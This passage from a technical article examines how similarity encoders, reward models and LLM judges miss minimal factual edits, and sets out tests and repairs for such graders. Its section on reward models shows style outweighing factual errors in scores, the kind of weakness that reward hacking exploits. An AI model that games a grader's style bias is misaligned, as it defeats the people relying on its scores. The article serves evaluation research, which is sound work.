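Adeola then trained the encoder on 66,610 of the triplets to produce a version called FOF-80M. The method, contrastive training, pulls the original towards its faithful rewrite and pushes it away from other texts, including the false near-copy. For each original A with rewrite P, the training minimises

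−log [exp(s(A, P)/0.05) ÷ Σ exp(s(A, D)/0.05)]

where s is cosine similarity and the sum covers the rewrite, the near-copy and the other texts in the batch. Dividing by 0.05 magnifies small differences. If we use the mean similarities and count only the rewrite and the near-copy, the fraction in brackets rises from 4% before training to 66% after it.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
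|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity of the false near-copy | 0.9919 | 0.9495 |
| Mean similarity of the faithful rewrite | 0.8269 | 0.9823 |
| Triplets in which the rewrite scored higher | 0.42% | 29.37% |
| ROC AUC (rewrites against near-copies) | 0.007 | 0.400 |
| Accuracy on inference between sentences | 71% | 53% |
| Rank correlation with human ratings of summaries' consistency | 0.21 | 0.02 |

After training, the true rewrites score 0.033 higher than the false texts on average, but they score higher in only about 29% of triplets, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. For the mean lead to be that large, the rewrites must lead by at least 0.11 on average in those triplets (0.0329 ÷ 0.2937). The encoder therefore learned to score some false texts well below the true rewrite while still ranking most of them above it.

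The training also made the encoder worse at other tasks. The task in the inference test is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A sentence can follow from another while leaving out some of its details, but FOF-80M had learned to treat missing details as differences. This also made it worse at scoring summaries. Experts rated one summary of a football article as fully consistent, but its similarity to the article fell from 0.91 to 0.45 after training. Another summary combined the right football names with false claims, and its similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.89. A developer who grades summaries would do better with the untrained encoder, though its correlation with the human ratings was also weak.

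#### The long rewrites

The rewrites average 574 words, about five times as many as the originals and near-copies, so the base encoder may have been reacting partly to length. When Adeola grouped the rewrites by how much they had grown, the near-copy led by an average of 0.12 in the quarter that had grown least and 0.22 in the quarter that had grown most. Length explains some of the gap, but even the least expanded rewrites were up to 3.56 times as long as their originals.

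After training, the encoder's results hardly depended on how much longer a rewrite was than its original. About 17% of the rewrites exceeded the encoder's input limit, so their endings were cut off, but excluding them raised the success rate only from 29.4% to 30.2%. These checks make it unlikely that the encoder merely learned to favour longer rewrites. They can't completely separate facts from style, because the true versions are all expanded rewrites while the false ones are near-copies. Adeola recommends adding false texts that match the rewrites in length and style.

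No one checked the rewrites by hand, and the published examples add small claims. The physics rewrite calls the calculations "comprehensive", and a rewrite about the game Bubble Witch calls it popular, and a strict grader could fairly mark down both. The 99.58% figure therefore measures how the encoder ranks a near-copy against a long and sometimes embellished rewrite. It would probably be lower with short, checked control rewrites.

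### Telling the encoder which fact matters

An encoder can distinguish false answers from correct ones more clearly if it is also given the question. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, collected 1,000 correct answers and had a language model change the key fact in each. In one pair, Alfred Wallace replaces Charles Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species*. A standard encoder, sentence-t5-large, gave the pairs a mean similarity of 0.91. After training, the mean fell to 0.45.

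Of the 29 encoders in the *Sentence Smith* study, this one was the best overall at ranking paraphrases above altered sentences, yet it still gave contradictory answers a similarity of 0.91.

Hoche and colleagues had a model answer each question ten times, then used a judge with reference answers to sort the answers into correct and wrong. They trained the encoder to place two correct answers close together and a wrong answer to the same question further away. The wrong answers were important because they shared the topic and much of the wording of the correct ones. The researchers then used agreement among a model's answers to predict whether it was right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the trained encoder scored 0.759, compared with 0.705 when the wrong answers came from other questions and 0.679 with no training.

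Unlike F2LLM, this encoder averages its arrows, so the result shows that training can overcome dilution. Two of the 13 words in the Darwin sentence change, so the toy model predicts a similarity of 0.85. It would predict 0.45 if the arrows for the two name words were about 2.6 times as long as the others. The trained encoder seems to work roughly this way. In 167 of 232 correct answers to quiz questions, its longest arrow fell on the words that gave the answer. A randomly chosen arrow would have fallen there about 4% of the time.

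The encoder still learned only to recognise whether two sentences agree. Two sentences naming Paris as the capital of France got a similarity of 0.975, and two naming Madrid got 0.980. If the reference answer is wrong, an encoder like this will give high scores to answers that repeat the error.

### Reward models

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score, which developers often use as the reward in reinforcement learning. It usually has no reference answer, so it can recognise a wrong birthplace only from memory. Most reward models learn from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. For each pair, training minimises

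−log σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the score of the preferred answer, r₂ is the score of the rejected one, and σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula rewards any feature that helps predict the preferred answer, including length. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite earlier counts showing that the preferred answer is the longer one in 56% to 63% of pairs in open datasets.

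An example in *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows style outweighing a factual error in a reward model's scores. A correct answer about Schrödinger's cat, which described it as an illustration of quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false answer raised its score to 4.66. Under the formula used in training, these scores give the correct answer a 50.2% chance of beating the short false answer and a 45.5% chance of beating the long one.

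RM-Bench would count scores of 4.48 and 4.47 as a success because it checks only which answer scores higher. A tester should also look at the size of the gap. Here the added clause changed the score by 0.19 and the factual error changed it by 0.01, so almost any difference in style would decide the result.

The benchmark has 1,327 prompts. For each of the 129 chat prompts, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer. After seeing 23 examples of corrupted sentences, it also wrote a version with a planted error, and people checked both. The mathematics and code parts use wrong answers that GPT-4o produced in repeated attempts, and the safety part tests whether refusals are appropriate. GPT-4o then wrote each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold text. A comparison counts as easy when the correct answer has the richer style, normal when the styles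 match, and hard when the wrong answer has the richer style.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, newly trained on 2024 preference data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| The same model, trained on reweighted data | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

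The Skywork model from 2024 had the highest average score of the nearly 40 models Liu and colleagues tested, but it did worse than chance on hard comparisons. Its successor, trained on 40 million preference pairs, gets 93.5% of those comparisons right, so style bias on this scale is no longer typical of the best reward models. It remains a problem for anyone who trains on older data, as the Gemma result shows.

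Wang and colleagues reduced the bias in Gemma by weighting training pairs according to their estimated effect on the easy, normal and hard comparisons. Accuracy rose by 14 points on hard comparisons but fell by 14 on easy ones and slightly on normal ones. The model relied less on style but didn't get better at telling correct answers from wrong ones in the same style. A tester who looked only at the hard comparisons could mistake this for better error detection.

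These percentages are also only a loose measure of how well reward models detect swapped facts. They average over all four parts of the benchmark, and the chat part contains less than a tenth of the prompts. GPT-4o restyled the true and false answers separately, so many pairs differ in more than the planted error. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models had more trouble with errors that models made on their own than with errors they were told to make.

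### When a changed number affects the score

Changing the numbers in a maths problem can greatly change the score a reward model gives a solution. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, scored worked solutions to maths problems, altered the input, and measured how much the scores changed. Replacing the numbers in the problem with random ones changed the scores most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Pairing a solution with a different problem generally had a smaller effect, and deleting the problem had the smallest.

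They also had reward models choose the best of several solutions. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions over four sets of problems.

| What the reward model saw | Best of 16 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model | Best of 8 solutions by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Solution with its problem | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution alone | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Solution with a different problem | 65.4% | 24.0% |
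| No reward model, one solution only | 64.4% | 24.8% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that these models mainly score a solution on whether it is coherent and fits the given problem. The results support this, though deleting the problem may remove little information because a worked solution often repeats the important numbers. The problem also mattered more in the Llama experiment, where deleting it removed three of the ten points gained by choosing among eight solutions.

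Changing a number in the problem creates a mismatch with the solution, which is also in the prompt. If the problem now mentions seven apples and the solution still starts with five, a reward model can detect this without knowing outside facts. Changing Warsaw to Kraków in an answer to "Where was Marie Curie born?" creates no such mismatch, because the question doesn't mention a city. To test knowledge of facts, a tester should change a detail that appears only in the answer, and nothing else in the prompt should contradict the new version.

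The measure used for the changed numbers also records only how far a score moved, so a model that raised its scores after the change would look as sensitive as one that lowered them by the same amount.

Even when the score falls, a single number doesn't show which word caused the drop. Reward models can produce a score after every token, but standard training uses only the last one. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) found that when standard models scored two answers at their halfway points, the scores predicted the better answer only 48% to 60% of the time. Extra training to make each score predict the final one raised this to between 58% and 89%, depending on the model, and barely changed accuracy on complete answers.

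When a list of Fibonacci numbers had 10 in place of 8, the score from a model trained this way dropped sharply at the 10. In principle, the same method could show whether a reward model reacts to a swapped date. But the model could detect the Fibonacci error from the rest of the list, since each number is the sum of the two before it, while the text around a wrong birthplace may contain nothing that reveals the mistake.

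## Finding out why a grader accepted a false text

A grader that gives the Kraków version of the Curie sentence full marks may lack the information that Curie was born in Warsaw. It may also have that information but fail to check the sentence against it, or detect the mistake but not lower the score. These failures produce the same score but need different fixes, so a tester who has counted the misses should next find out what caused them. Five causes account for most misses by a prompted judge, and each has a simple test.

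| Possible cause | Test | Sign of this cause | Evidence that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader doesn't know the fact | Ask for the fact directly | Wrong answers however the question is worded | Direct, though rarely separated from the other causes |
| It knows the fact but doesn't check | Ask it to list and verify every name, date and number | It now finds the error | Direct in models that answer questions, inferred for graders |
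| It reads what it expects | Have it copy out the passage | The copy contains the true word | Direct in models that write summaries, mostly inferred for graders |
| It checks only the gist | Read its explanation | It approves the main point and ignores the detail | Direct in graders for lost hedges, inferred for swapped facts |
| It sees the error but doesn't lower the score | Compare the explanation with the score | It names the error and the score stays the same | Direct in graders |

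The tests need a grader that can answer questions and explain its verdicts. They don't suit similarity scores, where a separate cause is that one changed word among many has little effect on the score. A judge with a reference answer can also miss an edit because it overrides the reference with its own judgment.

### Whether the grader knows the fact

For the Kraków edit, the tester asks "Where was Marie Curie born?" in a new conversation, so that the false text can't influence the answer. The tester should ask in several ways, because a model may fail on one wording of a question and succeed on another. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use this variation to classify errors. They repeat a question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, but never add a hint. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error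 a semantic illusion. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. If none does but the model sometimes answers "I don't know", they put the question in a separate group.

Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with labels based on all 30 (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8), so ten is a reasonable number. Extra phrasings can only move a fact from unknown to known, so the count of unknown facts is an upper limit.

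One right answer is weak evidence that a model knows a fact, though. On the questions that Kim and colleagues labelled semantic illusions, the median share of right answers was 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. A grader that names Warsaw once in eight attempts has little basis for rejecting Kraków. Even a model that guesses right only 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one right answer in ten independent attempts. The tester should therefore record how many of the ten answers are right and require at least six, say, before concluding that the grader knows the fact.

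Graders miss some errors because they don't know the correct fact. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, could seldom correct the errors it located in HaluCheck. It is harder to tell how many errors graders miss for this reason alone. GPT-4-Turbo missed far fewer errors when it had a reference answer, but a reference both supplies the fact and makes checking easier.

### Semantic illusions in people and models

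The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. In *From Words to Meaning* (1981), Erickson and Mattson reported that many people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on ...", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The usual explanation is partial matching, in which a person compares the question with a remembered story and accepts a match that is close enough. The ark, the animals and the pairs all fit, and Moses, like Noah, is a major figure of the Old Testament, so the mismatch doesn't stand out. A swapped name in a graded text is likewise one wrong detail among many that fit.

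Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, wrote 50 new questions of this kind and gave them to OpenAI's models of the time. One question asked who designed the Sagrada Família, "located in Madrid". If a model answered "Gaudí" without objecting, the researchers reset it and asked where the church is. They counted the first answer as an illusion only if the model then correctly answered Barcelona. The most capable version of GPT-3 missed the error in 72% of the questions, and people missed it in 64%. The researchers describe this check only for the models, so the human figure may include people who didn't know the fact. GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly.

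Smaller models mostly failed in other ways. More than half of the answers from one early version of GPT-3 showed that it lacked the knowledge or couldn't follow the question. A model has to know that the church is in Barcelona before it can overlook that Madrid is wrong. As graders learn more facts, we should expect fewer of their misses to come from ignorance and a larger share to come from the other four causes.

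The choice of false word also matters. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, asked models in which comic strip Snoopy is a black and white cat, or a black and white mouse, when Snoopy is in fact a dog. ChatGPT, like people, noticed fewer errors when the wrong word was close in meaning to the right one. Vicuna, a smaller open model, did not show this difference. If the pattern holds for graders, they will miss a false place name more often when it is similar to the true one, as with Kraków, than when it is not, as with Nairobi.

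These results describe models that are now several generations old, so they are more useful today as test designs than as estimates of error rates. The 2026 definition is broader than the original one and includes wrong answers to plain questions that contain no false word. For a grader, it covers every case where the grader accepts a false statement but can state the fact, whether it skipped the detail, misread it or looked only at the gist. The label separates ignorance from all other causes, which the remaining tests have to tell apart.

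### Knowing a fact without checking it

A model may correct a falsehood when a question draws attention to it and accept the same falsehood when the question is about something else. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, measured this in Minerva-7B, a small Italian–English model. They took 25 facts and presented a false version of each in five ways. When they stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted between one and four of the 25 falsehoods. When they only presupposed the falsehood, it accepted 18. A prompt of this second kind might be "Which prize did Marie Curie, who was born in Kraków, share in 1903?"

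Many grading prompts resemble the second kind, because they ask how helpful or complete an answer is and the false word is part of the material. A prompt that asks whether the answer contains a factual error is closer to the first kind. This comparison is an inference, since Minerva was answering questions, not grading. A model of its size may also be easier to mislead than a current judge.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives an example in which a model objects to a missing fact but not to an invented one. The problem mentions 14 items but no price. The model said it couldn't work out the total in dollars when the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", but answered $42 when it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3". An edited text likewise isn't missing a fact, because it still gives a birthplace, Kraków, even though that birthplace is false. The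 example is weaker than it looks, because "given that" normally introduces an assumption, which makes $42 a sensible reply. Models failed more clearly on a reading test, where they sometimes attributed an invented figure to the passage itself.

A tester can check for this cause by showing the grader the false text again and asking it to list and verify every name, date and number. Hagendorff and colleagues tried a simpler version with GPT-3, adding "Think carefully and check the question for invalid assumptions" to each question. Correct answers rose from 18% to 54%, and answers that accepted an invalid assumption fell from 72% to 28%. So for many of the questions, the model already had the knowledge and only needed to be told to use it.

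Such an instruction also suggests that something is wrong. All 50 questions contained a false assumption, so the experiment can't show how often the model would have objected to questions without one. A tester should also run the checklist on the unedited texts, and count an error as found only if the grader both rejects Kraków and supplies Warsaw.

### Traces of the fact inside the model

Researchers can also look for a fact in a model's internal state, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Davide and Collovà used a method that estimates which words a middle layer is ready to produce. In 25 cases, Minerva gave the false answer even though the true one ranked among the top candidates inside the model. When they removed the component associated with the false word, the model answered correctly in 11 of the 25. Removing a random component never did this. In those 11 cases,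 the fact was available, but the false word in the prompt had displaced it.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, with 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A simple classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly using the model's internal state at any layer from the fifth onwards. Yet the model made up an answer about 70% of the time on a set of 100 invented subjects.

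Only ten of the 50 invented items concern dates, including one about a "Treaty of Valmora". In a separate test, the model declined to answer four of 30 questions built around plausible dates, numbers and institutions, compared with 12 of 30 about obviously invented names. Galeone and colleagues report no classifier result for the 30 plausible questions, so the classifier's perfect detection and the model's lowest refusal rate come from different sets of items.

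The internal signal could be used to make the model refuse more often. Adding a component to the model's state that combined the signal for invented things with one for refusing raised refusals on the 30 plausible questions from four to 18, with one false refusal among 55 questions about real things. Llama 3.2-1B refused the questions about invented things without this change, so the failure to act on the signal isn't universal.

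None of this shows that a grader's internal state would differ between Kraków and Warsaw. Norlandia is an unfamiliar name, whereas the false Curie sentence combines familiar names wrongly. The researchers found that Gemma's internal state also differed between well-known and obscure real things, which suggests that it tracks familiarity. Swapping one well-known city for another barely changes how familiar the names are.

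### Restoring the familiar name

If a grader has replaced a wrong word with the right one, it can't mark the error down. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, EACL 2026) measured how often models make such replacements when they write. For example, a model summarizing a text that calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period may call him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, which is true but misreports the text.

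The researchers used two methods to swap names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts. One method added random noise to a word's embedding and took the nearest word in a fixed vocabulary, which could turn Einstein into Bohr. The other had a language model choose a plausible name of the same type. A program then counted a name as restored if the output contained the true name and not the false one.

Most summaries mentioned neither name, which keeps the published rates low. The table's last column instead gives restorations as a share of the cases where GPT-4o's output contained at least one of the two names.

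| Task for GPT-4o | How the false name was chosen | Restored, all swaps | Restored, where either name appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Embedding | 5.35% | 32% |
| Summary, names central to the topic | Embedding | 20.51% | 43% |
| Rephrasing | Embedding | 10.47% | 20% |
| Summary | Language model | 2.11% | 10% |
| Summary, names central to the topic | Language model | 7.04% | 10% |
| Rephrasing | Language model | 2.28% | 4% |

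The rows for names chosen by a language model are the better guide to minimal factual edits. The embedding method replaces even a name of several words with a single vocabulary item, so some of its swaps probably read oddly and prompt correction. Models also restored the original name without comment more often than they openly corrected the swap. In ordinary summaries with embedding swaps, the original and replacement names appeared together in only 0.65% of cases, and not all of those were corrections.

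Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o's summaries restored 11.81% of the names from the first quarter of a text and 0.97% of those from the last quarter. Much of this difference arises because summaries mention early names more often. In cases where the summary included either the original name or its replacement, the rates were 41% and 21%. When GPT-4o rephrased the text instead, the rates were 22% and 21%, so an edit's position matters much less if the model has to reproduce the whole passage.

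Larger models generally restored more names than smaller ones, presumably because they have memorized more of the true names. Telling the models to use only the given text roughly halved the rate at which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 restored names.

All these models were writing or answering questions. The nearest evidence from graders is the reasoning that Aarnes and Setty read, in which models ignored a planted minus sign and filled in hidden digits before checking a claim. The copying test isn't conclusive on its own. If Warsaw appears in the copy, the grader restored the name when writing and probably did something similar when grading. A faithful copy is weaker evidence, because word-for-word copying is easier than summarising and may not involve the grader's knowledge. The grader's checklist and explanation can also help. If they describe the text as containing Warsaw, the grader assessed a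 sentence that wasn't there.

### Approving the gist

*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) provides the clearest case of a grader that approves the main point but misses a damaging change. It examines the notes that AI assistants store about conversations. A user says "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", and the assistant stores a note that Alice became an administrator on August 3, 2026. The note keeps the claim but omits that it was hearsay, and a later program might rely on the note to give Alice access.

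Kwon gave judges each note with its source and asked whether the note would mislead a later reader. A human labeller had marked 20 of the 44 notes as misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 14 of the 20 and raised no false alarms. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 10 and raised one false alarm. Their balanced accuracies were about 0.65 and 0.73.

Haiku's stated reasons for accepting misleading notes were that they captured the "core fact" or preserved the key information. Haiku did far better on 46 notes that Kwon wrote to defeat a word-list checker, catching about 24 of the 26 misleading ones. Kwon's explanation is that the judge detects when a note leaves out hearsay if the source marks it with obvious phrases such as "rumor has it", but passes notes that read plausibly. Haiku also quoted the source for 89 of the 90 notes in the two sets, so a quotation doesn't show that a judge compared every detail.

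The results come from one prompt and two models, and asking whether a text would mislead a reader may itself draw attention to the main point. The errors also differ from swapped facts, because dropping the words "someone said" leaves the central claim in place, while changing Warsaw to Kraków can make it false. A judge that checks the gist should still catch that swap if the question is where Curie was born, but it is more likely to miss a wrong birthplace in a long answer about her research.

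A grader's explanation is also generated text, and it may not reflect what determined the score. A grader could write "The main facts are correct" whether or not it compared any facts. To find out, the tester can plant an error in the main claim of the same text, which a grader that checks the main facts will catch.

### Naming the error and keeping the score

A grader's explanation sometimes mentions the mistake even though the score doesn't change. In the FBI study, Doddapaneni and colleagues looked at cases where a planted error hadn't changed the score and used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check whether the explanations reported any mistake. Under the plain prompt, about 7% of GPT-4-Turbo's misses on factual errors came with an explanation that mentioned a mistake, so taking the explanations into account barely lowered its miss rate.

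That share is approximate. GPT-3.5-Turbo checked for any mistake, so some explanations may have criticised something other than the planted error. It may also have missed some relevant remarks.

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, repeated the analysis with newer models that judge images and text together. They planted more than 4,000 errors and harmless changes in generated images and in answers about images, for example changing a dalmatian to a labrador. Gemini 2.5 Flash then read the Gemini judge's explanations. As in the earlier study, explanations revealed only slightly more errors than scores did. The gap was wider when the judge scored one answer than when it compared two. A likely reason is that a judge choosing between two nearly identical answers has little besides the error to base its choice on, whereas a judge scoring one answer can treat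 a small error as too minor to lower the score.

The tester must check which mistake an explanation names, because judges also react to harmless changes. On answers about images, with the plain prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its score for 68% of the planted errors and 57% of the harmless changes. A judge that reacts this often may well mention a mistake without having found the planted one. When it compared two answers, 87% of the errors and 85% of the harmless changes affected its verdict. That gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.51, which is close to chance, although Khan and colleagues recommend comparison as the most reliable method.

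A score may stay the same after a date is changed because the prompt is too broad or the scale too coarse to allow a deduction for one wrong date. The tester should read the scoring instructions before concluding that the grader is at fault.

### Sorting 100 misses

Suppose a tester has 100 misses by a judge that grades from memory and explains each score. The numbers here are invented.

1. The tester asks for each fact directly, in ten phrasings. For 34 facts the judge gives fewer than six right answers. It knows the other 66.
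2. The tester shows the judge the 66 false texts again and asks it to list and verify every name, date and number. It rejects the planted error and supplies the true value in 54, and accepts the other 12.
3. The tester has the judge copy out those 12 passages. Three copies contain the true word in place of the false one.
4. The tester returns to the original explanations for the 54 errors that the checklist exposed. In 21 of them the judge approves the main facts and doesn't mention the altered detail.
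5. The tester compares the other 33 explanations with their scores. Eight name the planted error although the score didn't fall. The remaining 25 repeat the false detail as if it were true, or discuss only style and completeness.

The checklist exposes errors that the judge missed for several different reasons. A tester who stopped after the second step would wrongly conclude that the judge missed all 54 because it didn't check them.

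| Result | Misses | What it justifies saying about semantic sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| The judge doesn't know the fact | 34 | From memory, the score can't reliably respond to these changes. With a reference answer it might. |
| It knows the fact but didn't check | 25 | The judge can recognise the change in meaning, but under this prompt the score doesn't depend on it. |
| It checked only the gist | 21 | The score doesn't respond to changed details. Whether it responds to a changed main claim needs a separate test. |
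| It named the error and kept the score | 8 | The explanation responds to the change in meaning and the score doesn't. |
| It restored the true word | 3 | Very little, because the judge may have scored a different sentence. |
| No test explains the miss | 9 | Only that the score didn't change. |

Some of the nine unexplained misses may be due to chance. The tester can check this by running the original prompt several more times. In other cases, the false text may have kept the judge from using a fact that it can state when the text is absent, as happened with Minerva.

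Only 54 of the 100 misses are cases where the judge could recognise the change in meaning but did not reflect it in the score. Reporting all 100 as insensitivity to meaning would nearly double that number. The misses also can't be used to measure false alarms, so the tester needs to have the control rewrites graded with both the original prompt and the checklist.

Counts from 100 misses are also rough. Wilson's formula gives a range of 25% to 44% for the true share of unknown facts (34 misses) and 4% to 15% for that of unpenalised errors (eight misses). The tester couldn't tell from these counts whether failing to check (25) or checking only the gist (21) is the more common cause.

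## Repairing the grader

The right repair depends on why the grader fails to penalize errors. A source text helps if the grader lacks the relevant fact, such as where Marie Curie was born, but not if it detects the wrong city and still gives full marks. The table lists the remedies in a sensible order for failures with mixed causes. A tester who has found one dominant cause can start with the matching row.

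| Remedy | Cause it treats | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Supply a source text or reference answer | The grader doesn't know the fact | The document is wrong or belongs to another question |
| Split the text into claims | It checks only the gist | False alarms add up |
| Require it to name the wrong words | It reads what it expects | It invents complaints |
| Allow reasoning | It knows the fact but doesn't check | It can still override the reference answer |
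| Allow web search | It doesn't know the fact, and no document is at hand | The retrieved page is wrong |
| State what one wrong fact costs | It sees the error but doesn't lower the score | False complaints cost more too |
| Train on minimal pairs | Misses that survive the other remedies | It learns to recognise the edits, not the errors |

### Supply a source

In tests by Kumar and colleagues, giving the judge the source text improved grading far more than using a stronger judge did. On answers written from retrieved passages, their most capable judge had an F1 score of 0.217 without the passages, while a mid-tier judge that could see them scored 0.336.

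They also separated the effects of several inputs. Giving the judge the source accounted for the whole 32-percentage-point improvement in finding errors. Stating the answer's requirements reduced false alarms the most, by 3.59 per clean answer. Showing the judge the question helped with neither. A prompt should therefore include both the source and the requirements. The tester can then rerun the cases the judge missed, and any it still misses probably have another cause.

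### Split the text into claims

A grader that checks only the gist can accept a biography with one wrong city because the rest is right. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes this as dilution of the error signal. A grader given only the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Kraków" has no correct text around the error to approve.

The model that splits the text into claims can accidentally correct the error, for example by writing "Warsaw" in the claim. *Decomposed Entailment* therefore has the splitter copy claims word for word. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) prompts the model to preserve dates, quantities, names and negations, and to split a compound statement if its parts could get different verdicts. A program can also check that every name and number in the claims appears in the original text.

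#### The EURECOM comparison

Gharsallah and colleagues compared claim splitting with ordinary judges on 500 texts. Their pipeline produced these texts by turning each of 100 correct answers into five versions with increasing numbers of errors. Six open-weight judges saw the question, the reference answer and one version, and scored that version from 1 to 5. The claim-splitting pipelines compared individual claims with the reference. A correlation of −1 would mean scores fell in exact proportion to the error level.

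| Method | Models | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer judge | Six, with 4 to 70 billion parameters | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS claim splitting | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claim splitting with a small comparison model | Gemma 3 12B or Llama-3.3-70B as splitter | −0.82 and −0.83 | −0.96 and −0.94 |

Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that pipelines detect factual errors significantly better than judges. Their results show that pipelines are better at tracking the number of errors, which is different from noticing a single error. Each error level changes more facts than the last, and splitting text into claims is a way of counting facts. The average RAGAS score fell from 1 to about 0.2, close to the share of facts that the pipeline leaves unchanged.

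Two imaginary graders show how far counting and noticing can diverge. Suppose that each gives the same five scores for every question:

| Grader | Scores for A0 to A4 | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every false version outright | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | −0.71 | −0.63 |
| Misses the errors in A1, then deducts for later ones | 5, 5, 4, 2, 1 | −0.96 | −0.95 |

The first grader never misses an error, yet its Pearson correlation is no better than those of the real judges. The second misses every A1 text but has a higher correlation than all the pipelines. The drop from A0 to A1 shows more directly whether a grader catches a single wrong date.

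The judges were also small or old by current standards, and the study didn't test reasoning. Only Llama-3.3-70B appears in both set-ups, with a correlation of −0.74 as a judge and −0.83 in a pipeline. Even this comparison changes two things at once, because in the pipeline Llama only splits the text and a separate model compares the claims. That model was trained to decide whether one statement follows from another.

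#### Newer judges

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested splitting answers into claims, using newer judges and closely matched prompts. With one prompt, the judge had to list the answer's claims and check each against a reference answer. With the other, it had to apply a rubric to the whole answer without listing claims. On TruthfulQA, half the answers repeated the reference and half were false, usually common misconceptions. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, half the answers were complete and half left out part of the reference.

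| Judge | False answers, split | False answers, whole | Incomplete answers, split | Incomplete answers, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 97.0% | 77.8% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 94.5% | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 96.8% | 56.5% | 72.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3% | 93.0% | 55.0% | 69.8% |

The columns give accuracy on each whole set, including the correct answers. Splitting did slightly better on falsehoods, though the difference was statistically significant only for Sonnet and Gemini. It did much worse on omissions, because a list of the answer's claims doesn't show what is missing. Listing the reference's claims instead and checking that the answer covered each one raised accuracy on ASQA to between 86.8% and 97.5% for the three judges tested with this method. It can catch a swapped fact if the reference gives the correct one, but not a false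 detail that the answer adds.

These results support splitting as a way to catch swapped facts, but the advantage is far smaller than the EURECOM correlations suggest. The correct answers were exact copies of the reference, so the test can't show how often splitting wrongly flags correct answers that are reworded. Zhang also had the judge do everything in one call, whereas a full pipeline checks the claims separately.

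#### What splitting costs

Every extra claim gives the grader another chance to raise a false alarm. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 2% of true claims, and the system rejects an answer if any claim is flagged. If the mistakes are independent, the share of correct 20-claim answers that it rejects is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

To keep that share to 5%, the grader could wrongly flag only about 0.26% of true claims.

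Now suppose one of the 20 claims is false and the grader detects it 90% of the time. The table compares some ways of turning the verdicts into a decision.

| Rule | Correct answers rejected | Answers with one error rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if any claim is flagged | 33% | 93% |
| Reject if at least two are flagged | 6% | 29% |
| Recheck each flagged claim, and reject if any is flagged again | 0.8% | 81% |

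Requiring two flags for a rejection would miss most minimal edits, since each makes only one claim false. Rechecking flagged claims looks much better, but the figures are based on the assumption that the two checks make mistakes independently. The same model with the same prompt will often repeat its error, so the second check should use another model or better evidence. Averaging the verdicts instead of rejecting on one flag dilutes the error again, because one false claim in 20 lowers a perfect score only to 0.95.

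Separate checks also take more computation, though the checker can be small. In a test by Kumar and colleagues, a small model that only decides whether a statement follows from a text found 92.7% of the errors in answers based on a source. A full LLM judge found 91.5%, and the small model raised a quarter fewer false alarms. The small model's balanced accuracy was only 0.522 on summaries, which paraphrase their sources more freely.

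### Require the grader to name the wrong words

Qiu and colleagues used the HaluCheck prompt, which requires the grader to quote the exact wrong words, as briefly as possible, and give a correction. A program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the text. If the grader flags "Warsaw" in a text that reads "Kraków", it has misread the swapped name as the familiar original. The correction shows whether the grader has the right fact or only guessed which detail was wrong.

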